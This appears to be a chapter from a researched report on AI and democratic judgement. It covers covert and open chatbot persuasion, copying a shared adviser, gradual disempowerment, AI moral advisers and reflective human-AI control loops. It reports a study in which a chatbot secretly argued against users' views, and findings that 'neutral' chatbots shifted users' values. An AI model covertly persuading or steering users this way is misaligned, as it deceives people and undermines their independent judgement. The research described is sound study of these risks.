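In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some had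 a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The single conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. This rarity explains only part of the result, because Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received the message changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.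 Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

### Why advice differs from campaigning

The covert result is weak evidence of what a biased adviser could do to people who consult it about politics. A campaign has to raise its subject with people who are thinking about something else, whereas people who ask for advice have already chosen the subject and want an answer.

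In another test, closer to advice, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions about five times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. This was still less than half the shift from the open conversation about basic income, though the two tests used different topics and instructions. The 21-point shift in the basic income test does not estimate the effect of ordinary advice, because the researchers had told that chatbot to argue against the participant.

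So far, few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of a week in September 2026, in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude. Almost 6 per cent were about politics, policy or social issues more broadly, and advice on a policy could influence someone's vote even if it doesn't mention voting.

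Officials don't have this protection. A benefits officer sees the score in every file, so the officer is exposed to any bias in the aid two hundred times a week. An aid that slightly influences each decision could therefore affect public policy more through a few officials than through many voters who rarely use it.

### When agreement stops being evidence

Democracies often treat wide agreement as a sign that a decision is sound. A theorem by the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet explains when this is reasonable. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out.

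Now suppose that 20 of them copy the same AI adviser, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. Nobody could tell from the votes that they had copied, but their mistakes no longer cancel out, and the majority is right only about 73 per cent of the time. If 40 copy it, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than one person deciding alone.

Even a better adviser can make the group less accurate while making each person more accurate. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, each of the 40 people gains by copying it, but if they all do, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time instead of 98.

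The calculation simplifies a great deal. People have never judged independently, since they share newspapers, parties and neighbours, and many political questions have no right answer. On those questions, the worry is that a majority vote would reflect the AI adviser's preferences rather than the voters' own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could gain power this way by deciding which positions their models argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

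There is evidence for only part of this process. The agent in the farming study had uniform preferences, but apparently no one has measured whether an electorate's opinions have become more alike because people consult the same models.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make this concern part of a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Each replacement may look sensible on its own, and a loss of human influence in one area can speed up losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need many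 workers could use their wealth to get laws that favor them.

Uniform AI advice would remove one of the remaining checks. Pensioners and other people who do no paid work keep much of their political influence because they can vote. But voting protects people's interests only if their votes reflect their own judgement of those interests.

Critics reply that AI systems that faithfully served their users would prevent this outcome. People could ask their advisers whether they were losing influence and how to respond, then act before it was too late. This is a serious reply, but not every system serves the people it affects. The risk score serves the city, not the warehouse worker whose benefit it may freeze. Citizens with loyal advisers might also see the danger and still fail to act together, especially if each city or company feared falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe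 a possible path, not a measured trend, and it is hard to say what observation over the next few years would count against it.

### AI that helps people deliberate

The best-known evidence that AI can improve democratic discussion comes from the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

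The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

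This differs from consulting an adviser because the participants supply the content. It is still unclear whether they reasoned better. A statement that most people can accept may be wise or merely vague, and the machine did not check whether anyone's opinion rested on a false belief. A shared adviser would also increase agreement, so an assembly would need to know how much its members had changed their minds because of each other.

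Later work suggests that AI can make people more open to opposing views. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more receptive to the other side, and showed less animosity towards their opponents, when they believed a message came from AI rather than a person. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The average reduction was larger than the change in views on basic income after open conversation in their own study.

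These benefits depend on the same openness that makes persuasion possible. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI on issues such as housing and immigration made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The conversations did not strengthen anyone's attitudes, even when the researchers had instructed the AI to do so. Losing confidence could be good or bad, depending on whether the person had been too sure of a poor argument or had thought the matter through.

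### Which route has the most support?

The idea that AI advice weakens democratic decision-making through officials has the strongest support, because people suffered serious harm in the Dutch affair under a system that used such advice. However, we can't tell from that case how much of the harm the model caused. The persuasion experiments isolate cause and effect much better, but the one closest to everyday use found little effect. The concern about uniformity has a sound theoretical argument but the least direct evidence.

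This order could change if people began to consult chatbots about politics as routinely as officials consult a score. AI companies can already count such conversations. If they published the figures regularly, the public could see whether this was happening.

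## What is a moral blind spot, and how could a machine reveal one?

The risk model in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair looked for patterns in parents' applications. Similar software could have looked for patterns in officials' decisions and shown them how they treated applicants of different nationalities. Some officials may have treated people unequally without realising it. They would have had a moral blind spot, because they missed something that mattered morally. Officials who deliberately searched for suspects by nationality had no such blind spot and would have learned little from the software.

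### How people miss the moral side of a choice

Companies often respond to a scandal with ethics training. In an excerpt from their book *Blind Spots*, business-school professors Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue that such training fails because it assumes people recognise a moral dilemma when they meet one. They study what they call bounded ethicality, in which people harm others in ways that conflict with their own conscious beliefs and preferences. The term adapts "bounded rationality", which Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* describes as Herbert Simon's account of the predictable biases that lead people to act against their real preferences.

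In one experiment, some participants divided a resource, such as time or energy, between themselves and another person, and then judged how ethical they had been. Others watched someone else divide it unfairly and judged that person. People who had been unfair themselves judged the act less harshly than people who had watched it. This is better evidence of a double standard than of a failure to notice an ethical problem, since the researchers asked everyone directly about the ethics of the act, which usually doesn't happen at work.

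The failure to notice a moral issue is called "ethical fading". Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, argue that it explains why negotiators act against their values without realising it. According to City Ethics' *Blind Spots III*, a commentary on the book, goals, rewards and even compliance systems can cause it. For instance, a benefits officer with a weekly target may come to see a frozen payment as a finished file. Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage (2011), in *Ethical Blindness*, also argue that the problem arises from how a person's way of making sense of a situation interacts with the context they work in. If they are right, showing the officer a blind spot may achieve little while the target stays.

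### What a system could report

A system might report three kinds of blind spot, and each needs different data.

| What the officer has missed | Example | Data the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or an affected person | A freeze would also hit a child who lives in the household part of the week | Information about the case that the officer has not looked at |
| An inconsistency across the officer's own decisions | The officer telephones some claimants first but opens an inquiry at once in similar cases | Many past decisions, with the details in which the files differed |
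| A principle | The officer asks whether the payment was correct, but never whether a six-week freeze is proportionate | The officer's reasons, and a list of principles to compare them with |

Missing facts are the easiest to confirm, because the officer can look them up. Inconsistencies are harder, because no two cases are exactly alike, and a difference in treatment is a blind spot only if nothing relevant explains it. Giubilini and Savulescu, two philosophers at Oxford, give the example of plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s, which led to military quarantines. Governments imposed none for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although these cause more illness and death. At least part of this apparent inconsistency has an explanation, because malaria spreads through mosquitoes and confining patients would make little sense.

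A missing principle is the hardest kind of blind spot to detect, because the officer may have considered proportionality without writing it down, or may have copied a sentence about it from the screen without considering it.

### Advisers and Socratic assistants

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that applies the user's own principles. Someone who cares about animals may still buy eggs from a farm that treats its hens badly, because nobody has time to research every farm while shopping. The user would tell the adviser which values matter, or answer questions so that it could work out a set of rules. It would then gather the facts and rank the options by how well they fit those values.

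This adviser would reveal a blind spot mainly when its advice surprised the user. Suppose a user wants to do as much good as possible, and the adviser recommends giving half their income to charity. The user could accept this, give a third of their income instead, or conclude that the principle is too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu think such surprises could help people reach wide reflective equilibrium, in which their principles, particular judgements and background theories fit together.

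Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the user would remain too passive. The user chooses the values and then only has to accept or reject each result, without needing to understand how it follows from them. If the adviser broke down, the user might decide no better than before. The user would also have little reason to question the values.

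They propose an assistant that asks questions. The user always gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks the facts, points out unclear concepts and faulty logic, and describes the main positions in the ethical debate. It could also warn users who are short of sleep or have not eaten for hours. If the officer wrote that a freeze was fair because the score was high, the assistant might ask what the score measures, and whether the officer would say the same about a claimant who had made an honest mistake.

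An assistant that asks questions can still steer its users. Lara and Deckers also want it to tell users when their view departs sharply from common sense or the law, without favouring either. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that this check introduces moral content while presenting it as neutral information. Lara's later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), distinguishes nudges that make people reflect from nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push them towards an answer. A question such as "Have you thought about the children?" could do either, depending on whether the officer has time to reflect.

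When philosophers first proposed these designs, no software could hold such a conversation well. Language models now can, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser that combines several of them and draws on reflective equilibrium.

### Showing experts the weights behind their choices

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) starts from what users choose, whereas advisers and Socratic assistants start from what users say about their values. Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (*BAIT*, 2021) developed it with methods that economists use to predict consumer behaviour. They tested it on the decision whether to recommend surgery or comfort care for premature babies with a severe bowel disease. These babies die without surgery, but with it up to half may die around the time of the operation, and most survivors have lasting problems.

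Four specialists listed 14 factors that might matter, such as birth weight, the brain scan and the parents' wishes. The researchers combined these into 35 invented cases, and 15 doctors said whether they would recommend surgery in each one. A statistical model then estimated how much weight the doctors had given each factor. Finally, the researchers showed the doctors these estimates.

The model adds up the weights for a case and converts the total into a probability. For a particular baby, the result might be that 18 per cent of the doctors would recommend surgery, with colours showing which factors raised or lowered the figure. If that baby's parents wanted surgery instead of comfort care, the published weights imply that the odds would rise about 8.6-fold, taking the figure to 65 per cent. This might surprise a doctor who believed that parents' wishes played only a small part.

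A surprising weight can have causes other than a blind spot. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, used the method with 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam, who decided in 25 invented cases whether to continue life support. In preparatory sessions, doctors had said that the expected length of stay would influence them, but in the experiment it had no significant effect. The doctors may have misunderstood their own reasoning, but Thoral and colleagues suggest instead that doctors know such forecasts are unreliable, or that the invented cases lacked the context needed to make the forecast meaningful. The method can't show which explanation is right, because it estimates only how much each factor counts.

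Doctors' choices on paper may also differ from those they make at the bedside. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* compared the model for premature babies with real cases at one hospital. A version based on that hospital's doctors matched the actual treatment 85 per cent of the time, and a nationwide version 80 per cent. In many of the mismatches, the parents' wishes seemed to have counted for more than the model predicted.

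### An invented example: two neighbourhoods

Suppose the city compares how its officers handled files with the same risk score in two neighbourhoods. They opened an inquiry at once in 70 of 100 files from the harbour and 38 of 100 from the hillside, and telephoned first in the rest. Missing payslips account for half of this apparent bias. Sixty of the harbour files lacked a payslip, compared with 20 of the hillside files. On the hillside, officers opened an inquiry at once in 70 per cent of files with a missing payslip and 30 per cent of complete ones. At those rates, they would have opened 54 inquiries at once in the harbour, which is 16 more than on the hillside. The actual difference was 32.

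The other 16 points might be due to the address, or to something the database does not record, such as what claimants said on the telephone. To find out, the city follows the BAIT method. Twenty officers each decide 40 invented files, in which the neighbourhood varies independently of everything else. They open an inquiry at once in these proportions:

| | Hillside | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips complete | 30% | 50% |
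| Payslip missing | 70% | 84% |

The model gives a missing payslip a weight of 1.7 and a harbour address a weight of 0.85, so an address that most of the officers would call irrelevant counts half as much as a missing payslip.

These weights describe the group as a whole. Each officer saw only ten files of each type, so one person's figures could easily be due to chance, and some officers may have ignored the address. An individual report would need many more decisions per person. The model can also pass on experts' mistakes, as ten Broeke and colleagues warn. If the screen showed a new officer that half of their colleagues would open an inquiry into a complete harbour file, the bias might look like professional opinion. The researchers therefore stress that the method predicts what experts *would* do, not what they *should* do.

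### What makes the information usable

The city could publish all 800 decisions and leave every officer as uninformed as before. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, distinguish this kind of openness from moral transparency. They call a thing morally transparent when a particular audience can get relevant and understandable information about it and use that information to explain how the thing supports or conflicts with the values at stake. They wrote mainly about algorithms, but the definition also fits a group of officers' decisions.

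How understandable information is depends on the reader. A statistician can use "harbour: 0.85", but an officer will learn more from seeing two otherwise identical files with their percentages side by side. Relevance depends on the purpose. An officer with an open file needs to know that the address may be influencing the decision, while a manager reviewing the office's policy also needs the breakdown by payslips. The information must also be accessible, since a report that only managers can open will not help the officer while deciding.

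The report should also include the number of decisions it is based on and a note of what it leaves out, so that officers can judge whether the pattern is real. They also need a way to act on it, such as telephoning before opening an inquiry. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy, which is a real danger here. If managers used individual reports to discipline officers, the officers might open inquiries in equal proportions without thinking about any of the claimants.

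### Changing values and unwelcome advice

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022), which Vallor co-wrote, argues that Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser does not fit human psychology because it assumes that people have stable values. The paper contends that people partly construct their values in response to each situation, and that experience can change those values quickly, as watching the video of George Floyd's murder did for some. An adviser that relies on the values people stated last year may wrongly treat moral growth as inconsistency.

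Giubilini and Savulescu largely accepted this criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), they and other colleagues proposed a language model trained on a person's writing and behaviour. It would track the person's changing values and act as a "moral mirror", showing where their conduct fell short. In their example, Alex values family but travels so much for a new job that visits home become rare. The system could point out this gap, and could also report that family now matters less to Alex than career. Nobody has tested such a system as a source of moral guidance.

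The same calendar could mean either that Alex is failing to live up to a value or that the value has changed. The more a system infers values from behaviour, the less it can show that behaviour conflicts with them, because it treats every lapse as evidence of a new priority. Only Alex can say which reading is right, so the system would have to ask, and Alex might not know yet.

People may also ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues expect users to accept what fits their existing views and reject the rest. If the adviser learned from these reactions, it would gradually tell users what they wanted to hear. The trolley-problem experiments give some reason to doubt that users would reject unwelcome advice, since AI advice often changed people's answers. But a report about one's own conduct is harder to accept than advice about a stranger on a bridge, and the double-standard experiment suggests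 that people readily excuse their own conduct. Giubilini and colleagues also warn that an environmentalist who learns how far they fall short might give up on the cause. Trials are needed to find out how professionals respond to such reports.

### Whose standard?

Calling something a blind spot assumes a standard for what the person ought to have noticed. The harbour figures show that the address affected decisions, but somebody still has to judge whether it should have. If designers make that judgement, the system will enforce their morality while appearing only to report facts.

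The best reply is that the standard can be the values the user would still hold after thinking them over with the facts in view. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's definition already works this way, since it requires a conflict with the person's own beliefs. An officer who agrees that the address should not matter has supplied the standard, and we can see from the figures how far the office falls short of it. This also answers Liu and colleagues' puzzle that people who can recognise good moral advice seem not to need it. The officer can still need the advice, because someone can know what fairness requires without knowing that their office is violating it.

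This reply works best for inconsistencies, but even then, consistency alone does not determine what the office should do. The office could treat both neighbourhoods alike by telephoning more people in the harbour, or by freezing more payments on the hillside. For missing facts and principles, someone has to decide beforehand what the system should flag, because no system can list everything an officer has not thought about.

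A person's considered values may also be bad. An officer who has reflected at length and still believes that harbour families are cheats is consistent, so a machine that only mirrored the officer's values would reveal no inconsistency. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that experts build in basic moral limits, such as never advising anyone to steal. Liu and colleagues reply that any such limit favours some principles over others, and that even plausible ones conflict. For example, a rule against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned shops. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that the idea of an artificial moral expert assumes that moral expertise exists, which is disputed.

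When a private individual chooses eggs, it seems right to rely mostly on that person's own values. An officer uses public power, so claimants are entitled to the standards that the law and the council have set, whatever the officer believes. But official standards can also be wrong. A system that took the harsh Dutch repayment rules as its standard would have wrongly attributed the blind spot to the case managers who warned about the rules' effects.

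## How would a system that reflects together with its user work?

A machine that checks officials against a fixed standard is only as good as that standard, and the Dutch repayment rules were a bad standard. Jonker and colleagues propose reflective hybrid intelligence, in which a person and an AI system together monitor how well they are upholding a value such as fairness and revise their standard for what that value requires in practice. The design combines wide reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy, with a control loop that engineers developed for self-managing computer systems.

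The proposal responds to a conflict between the two conditions for meaningful human control. To track moral reasons, a system must adapt when circumstances change. But if it adapts by itself, people may stop understanding what it does, and then nobody meets the tracing condition. Jonker and colleagues hope joint reflection will let the system change while somebody still understands it.

### Wide reflective equilibrium

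John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" when discussing how a society should distribute its goods. People have moral judgements about particular cases and general principles, and the two often conflict. People reach reflective equilibrium by going back and forth, adjusting one or the other until the two fit together. The equilibrium is wide if it also includes scientific or philosophical background theories that independently support the judgements and principles.

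Suppose the benefits officer follows the principle that claimants with the same score should be treated the same. Another claimant with the warehouse worker's score has just had their payment frozen, but the officer judges that freezing the warehouse worker's payment would be wrong because the household is behind on rent. The officer could give up this judgement as favouritism, or amend the principle so that expected hardship counts as well as the score. Research on how six weeks without income affects households in arrears would support the amendment, whatever the officer feels about this claimant. Without such outside support, people can tailor a principle to fit a prejudice.

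The method does not determine which belief should be revised when beliefs conflict. Jonker and colleagues stress that it is nothing like an algorithm for moral decisions, and that it is valuable because it makes people's justifications open to one another. In their design, the software stores and organises the material for reflection, and users adjust their beliefs in conversation.

### A control loop with a moral knowledge base

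The loop is called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge, and comes from work by Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess in 2003. A program that runs a website, for example, might monitor how fast pages load, analyse why they have slowed down, plan to add a server, and then add it. The shared knowledge would include a target, such as half a second per page. The loop was originally meant to relieve people of this work, but Jonker and colleagues bring people back in wherever the work has moral implications.

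Nobody in the website's loop questions the half-second target. In the reflective version, the knowledge base holds the three elements of wide reflective equilibrium (principles, judgements and background theories), and all of them are open to challenge. Principles can be rules or numerical indicators, and judgements can be a dataset of decisions that people have accepted as moral. Background theories can describe the limits of how people and machines process information.

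If the city used its officers' past files as the dataset, the knowledge base would include their bias against the harbour. Reflective equilibrium allows people to discard a judgement that does not survive scrutiny, so the city would need a way to remove such decisions from the dataset.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same three elements to the training of language models. The judgements include human preference data, and ethical theories and legal frameworks serve as background. Its aim is a stable policy for how a model should behave, whereas Jonker and colleagues want a particular person or group to work out what a value means in their own decisions.

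### One turn of the loop

In the *monitor* step, the person and the system must check the indicators regularly, and they agree beforehand who watches what. The system can compare thousands of files and report the gap between the harbour and the hillside. The officer can add what no indicator records, such as harbour claimants' complaints that their payslips arrive late. When something looks wrong, either side can raise a challenge, which Jonker and colleagues call a contestation.

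In the *analyse* step, the system and the officer explain their reasoning to each other. The system shows how much of the gap comes from missing payslips, and the officer explains why a missing payslip is weak evidence about a harbour claimant. Each must also ask questions to check that its explanation has worked, and these may call for further explanation.

If they conclude that something should change, they *plan* what to change, who will be responsible for it, and how to monitor the result. They might decide that officers must telephone first when only a payslip is missing. Either side can suggest bringing in outside expertise, such as a debt counsellor or another AI system, and the person decides whether to do so. They log the changes and the reasons for them, including any decision that they needed no outside expertise. A claimant who appealed could then find out who adopted the rule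 and why, which the office's current log of clicks does not show.

*Executing* the plan means putting the new rule into effect and watching how the change goes. If the extra calls made officers rush their other files, the person and the system would have to revise the plan.

The person has the final say on every change. Jonker and colleagues justify this by arguing that AI systems may be unable to interpret values with enough sensitivity to context, that a person must understand the system morally for anyone to be responsible for it, and that in some morally difficult situations we do not want a machine to decide at all. Better models could weaken the first argument, but not the other two.

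The division of labour below that level is more flexible. For each task, the designers rate whether the person and the system can each do all of it reliably, do all of it with some errors, contribute with help, or not do it at all. They repeat this analysis whenever the system changes, so a more capable model could take over more of the work.

An officer with twelve minutes per file could not go through all this for each claimant. The office would have to do it periodically, perhaps monthly, for its general pattern of decisions.

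### Three principles and four possible deals

Jonker and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical Reflective Pocket Negotiator. It extends the Pocket Negotiator, an existing program that estimates what each party wants, plots the possible deals on a graph and helps its user to bid. The user in their example wants to negotiate fairly, and the program offers three principles for judging the outcome:

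- **Equity:** each party's share is proportional to what they invested.
- **Equality:** the parties do about equally well, whatever they invested or need.
- **Need:** the party in greater need gets the larger share.

The judgements in the knowledge base are the two parties' own views of what is fair in the negotiation, which they may conceal to gain an advantage. The background theories cover unequal bargaining power and people's tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. An early bid can be lopsided as long as the final deal is fair, so it matters when a bid is made. Jonker and colleagues leave it to the user to sense when the negotiation is nearly over, because existing negotiation programs could not detect this.

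Suppose the user is selling a used van to a poorer neighbour who needs it for work. Four deals are possible, with different prices and payment terms. For each party, the program rates every deal's utility, or value to them, from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best).

| Deal | User | Neighbour | Lower of the two | Distance from the needs line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
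| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.25 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | **0.04** |
| D | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All four deals lie on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. For equality, the program looks for the egalitarian point, the deal on the frontier that is best for whoever does worse:

egalitarian point = the deal *a* on the frontier with the largest value of min(*u*₁(*a*), *u*₂(*a*))

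Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parties' utilities. The published formula has "argmin" instead of "min", which must be a mistake, because argmin would return the party with the lower utility rather than the utility itself. The egalitarian point is deal B, where the lower utility is 0.60. B is also the deal closest to the graph's diagonal, along which both utilities are equal.

The program represents need with a second line on the graph, the Line of Balanced Needs. Jonker and colleagues give no formula for it, so suppose the user decides that the neighbour's situation justifies giving the neighbour 1.5 times the user's own utility. The deal closest to that line is C.

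The worst deal each party would accept can be a misleading measure of need. Jonker and colleagues point out that someone in desperate need may accept almost anything, while a rich person can afford to hold out. A program that relied on this measure would treat the poorer party as needing less.

B and C have the same total utility, 1.30, so adding up the benefits doesn't show which is better. That depends on whether fairness means equality or need, and then on how much the need should count. If the user thought the neighbour should get twice as much utility, the closest deal would be D. The program can calculate the result of each choice, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. Showing B and C together with the principle behind each makes the moral choice visible and leaves it to the user, whereas showing only "fairest deal: B" makes the choice for them.

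The decimals also look more certain than they are. The program can only estimate the neighbour's utilities. A rating of 0.60 for each party does not mean that they are equally well off, because each person's scale runs from their own worst outcome to their own best.

### The other party objects

In the hypothetical case, the user chooses the principle of need and makes a generous offer, which the other party rejects. The program detects that the other party's bids are moving towards equal utilities, and shows the user the rejected offer as evidence. It cannot follow the parties' conversation, so the user has to ask what is wrong. The other party answers that an unequal deal is unacceptable, and the user realises that the offer has hurt the other party's pride. The user then suggests adding a side job that the other party would do and that would really help the user.

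In the van example, the neighbour could pay the low price in deal C and also paint the user's garage. If the painting raises the user's utility by 0.15 and lowers the neighbour's by 0.05, both end up with a utility of 0.70. The user does as well as in deal B, and the neighbour does better.

Jonker and colleagues say that equality and need now coincide. With these numbers, this is true only if the user changes what counts as meeting the need. By the earlier ratio, the neighbour should still get 1.5 times the user's utility. But the user may decide that the neighbour's need was for an affordable van, which the new deal still provides. The neighbour's judgement would then have led the user to revise a principle, as reflective equilibrium is supposed to allow.

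The user had not noticed their own assumption that the neighbour would welcome generosity. The program helped by detecting a pattern in the bids, but the neighbour, who was not part of the reflecting team, provided the explanation. A benefits claimant has no bid to reject, and could be subject to a rule that the officer and the system had reflected on at length without asking any claimant. The city would need to include appeals and complaints in the monitoring step.

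### What researchers have built since

Jonker and colleagues report no prototype or user trial. The closest follow-up work also comes from Delft, but it is about big personal decisions, such as changing jobs or having a child, and does not test fairness or any other moral value.

In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, including Jonker, tested a chatbot of the same name that asks questions and gives no advice. It sorts what users write into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It counts the thoughts and elaborations in each category and asks more about the neglected ones. The 128 participants used either this chatbot or one that had the same language model and goals but did not track their thoughts this way. Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72 per cent agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared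 with 44 per cent in the other group. The simpler chatbot drew more analytical language from all its users, regardless of how they had begun.

These results are weak evidence of how well anyone reasoned. The researchers measured reflection by counting types of words, and some of Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions asked directly about gut feelings and what the user's heart wanted, so we would expect more emotional language. The researchers also conclude that Reflecti-Mate preserved each person's dominant style of thinking, but people who began with unusually emotional language seem to have used less of it with either chatbot. A drop like that could happen by chance after any extreme first measurement.

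A later experiment, reported in *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), comes closer to joint reflection. Whenever the chatbot would normally have changed the subject, it paused and described the imbalance it had found. It then asked whether the user recognised the imbalance, what might explain it, and what to explore next. Across 232 such pauses, the 62 participants recognised the imbalance 89 per cent of the time.

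Participants' explanations varied widely. In 28 per cent of cases they said they had deliberately concentrated on one aspect, and in 14 per cent they gave an emotion, such as guilt, as the reason. For one set of 19 pauses that looked alike to the chatbot, they gave eight different kinds of explanation. A system can therefore detect that someone has neglected a subject, but not whether they overlooked it or chose to set it aside. This supports the two-way explanations in the analyse step, although the researchers acknowledge that participants' explanations may be rationalisations.

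Participants chose the direction the chatbot would have taken in only 45 per cent of cases. When they continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant category 74 per cent of the time, which the researchers present as broader reflection. But if all three categories were on offer, people choosing at random would have done so 67 per cent of the time. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show that describing the pattern caused this shift.

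### Does the design depend on AI being bad at ethics?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) challenges the assumption that machines cannot interpret values, which was easier to make when Jonker and colleagues wrote their chapter. The study used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas, they included 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had covered only 68 to 72 per cent.

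The models also listed points that the philosophers had missed, and in a set of 100 cases these outnumbered the points the models had missed by more than two to one. However, about 45 per cent of the models' additional points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, and the two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits.

Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. A model with three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, so the test may not require much judgement. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could fail in messier situations where it has to work out for itself what matters.

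Models' verdicts are much less dependable than their lists. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, had nine leading models act as agents in three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. In the most extreme case, this changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. The agents had to choose between two actions under time pressure, so an adviser that could discuss both options might do better.

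These findings weaken the proposal's assumption that the person will notice moral considerations the machine cannot. In the van negotiation, a current model might well warn the user that charity can hurt someone's pride. But the findings also support having the system raise considerations and leave the weighing to the person, because a verdict that can depend on the wording of a question is a poor basis for a decision about someone's income. Even if models became consistent, the city would still need somebody who understood its rules and could answer for them.

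### Who frames the reflection?

Even if the user has the final say, the system influences the decision through the options it offers and how it explains them. The Reflective Pocket Negotiator offers a menu of three principles, all about outcomes, although fairness in negotiation can also concern the process. It explains need with the example of a poor parent who has a family to feed, and equity with a business deal at market value. The example of the family might itself lead a user to choose need. Users can add a value to the initial menu, but they have to notice that it is missing.

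Language models may narrow the choice in a similar way. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values accounted for 82 per cent of the values that models mentioned when justifying moral judgements, compared with 35 per cent for people. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that models can produce a wider range when asked for a full list, so the range depends heavily on the designer's instructions.

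Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) provide the best evidence that neutral-looking conversation can steer people, in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner does not want to live. Three groups first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

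Compared with the readers, all three conversation groups moved towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change came from giving more importance to values such as achievement and power, and their concern for others hardly fell. The effect had largely disappeared after the next dilemma, which they handled without AI. How highly people rated the chatbot did not predict how far they moved.

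The models' framing may not be the cause, since the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and talking a dilemma through with anyone might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues also did not score which side the participants' advice favoured, so the experiment does not show that anyone decided differently. Even a short-lived effect could matter to an officer who consulted such a system before every decision, because each conversation would begin before the effect of the last had faded.

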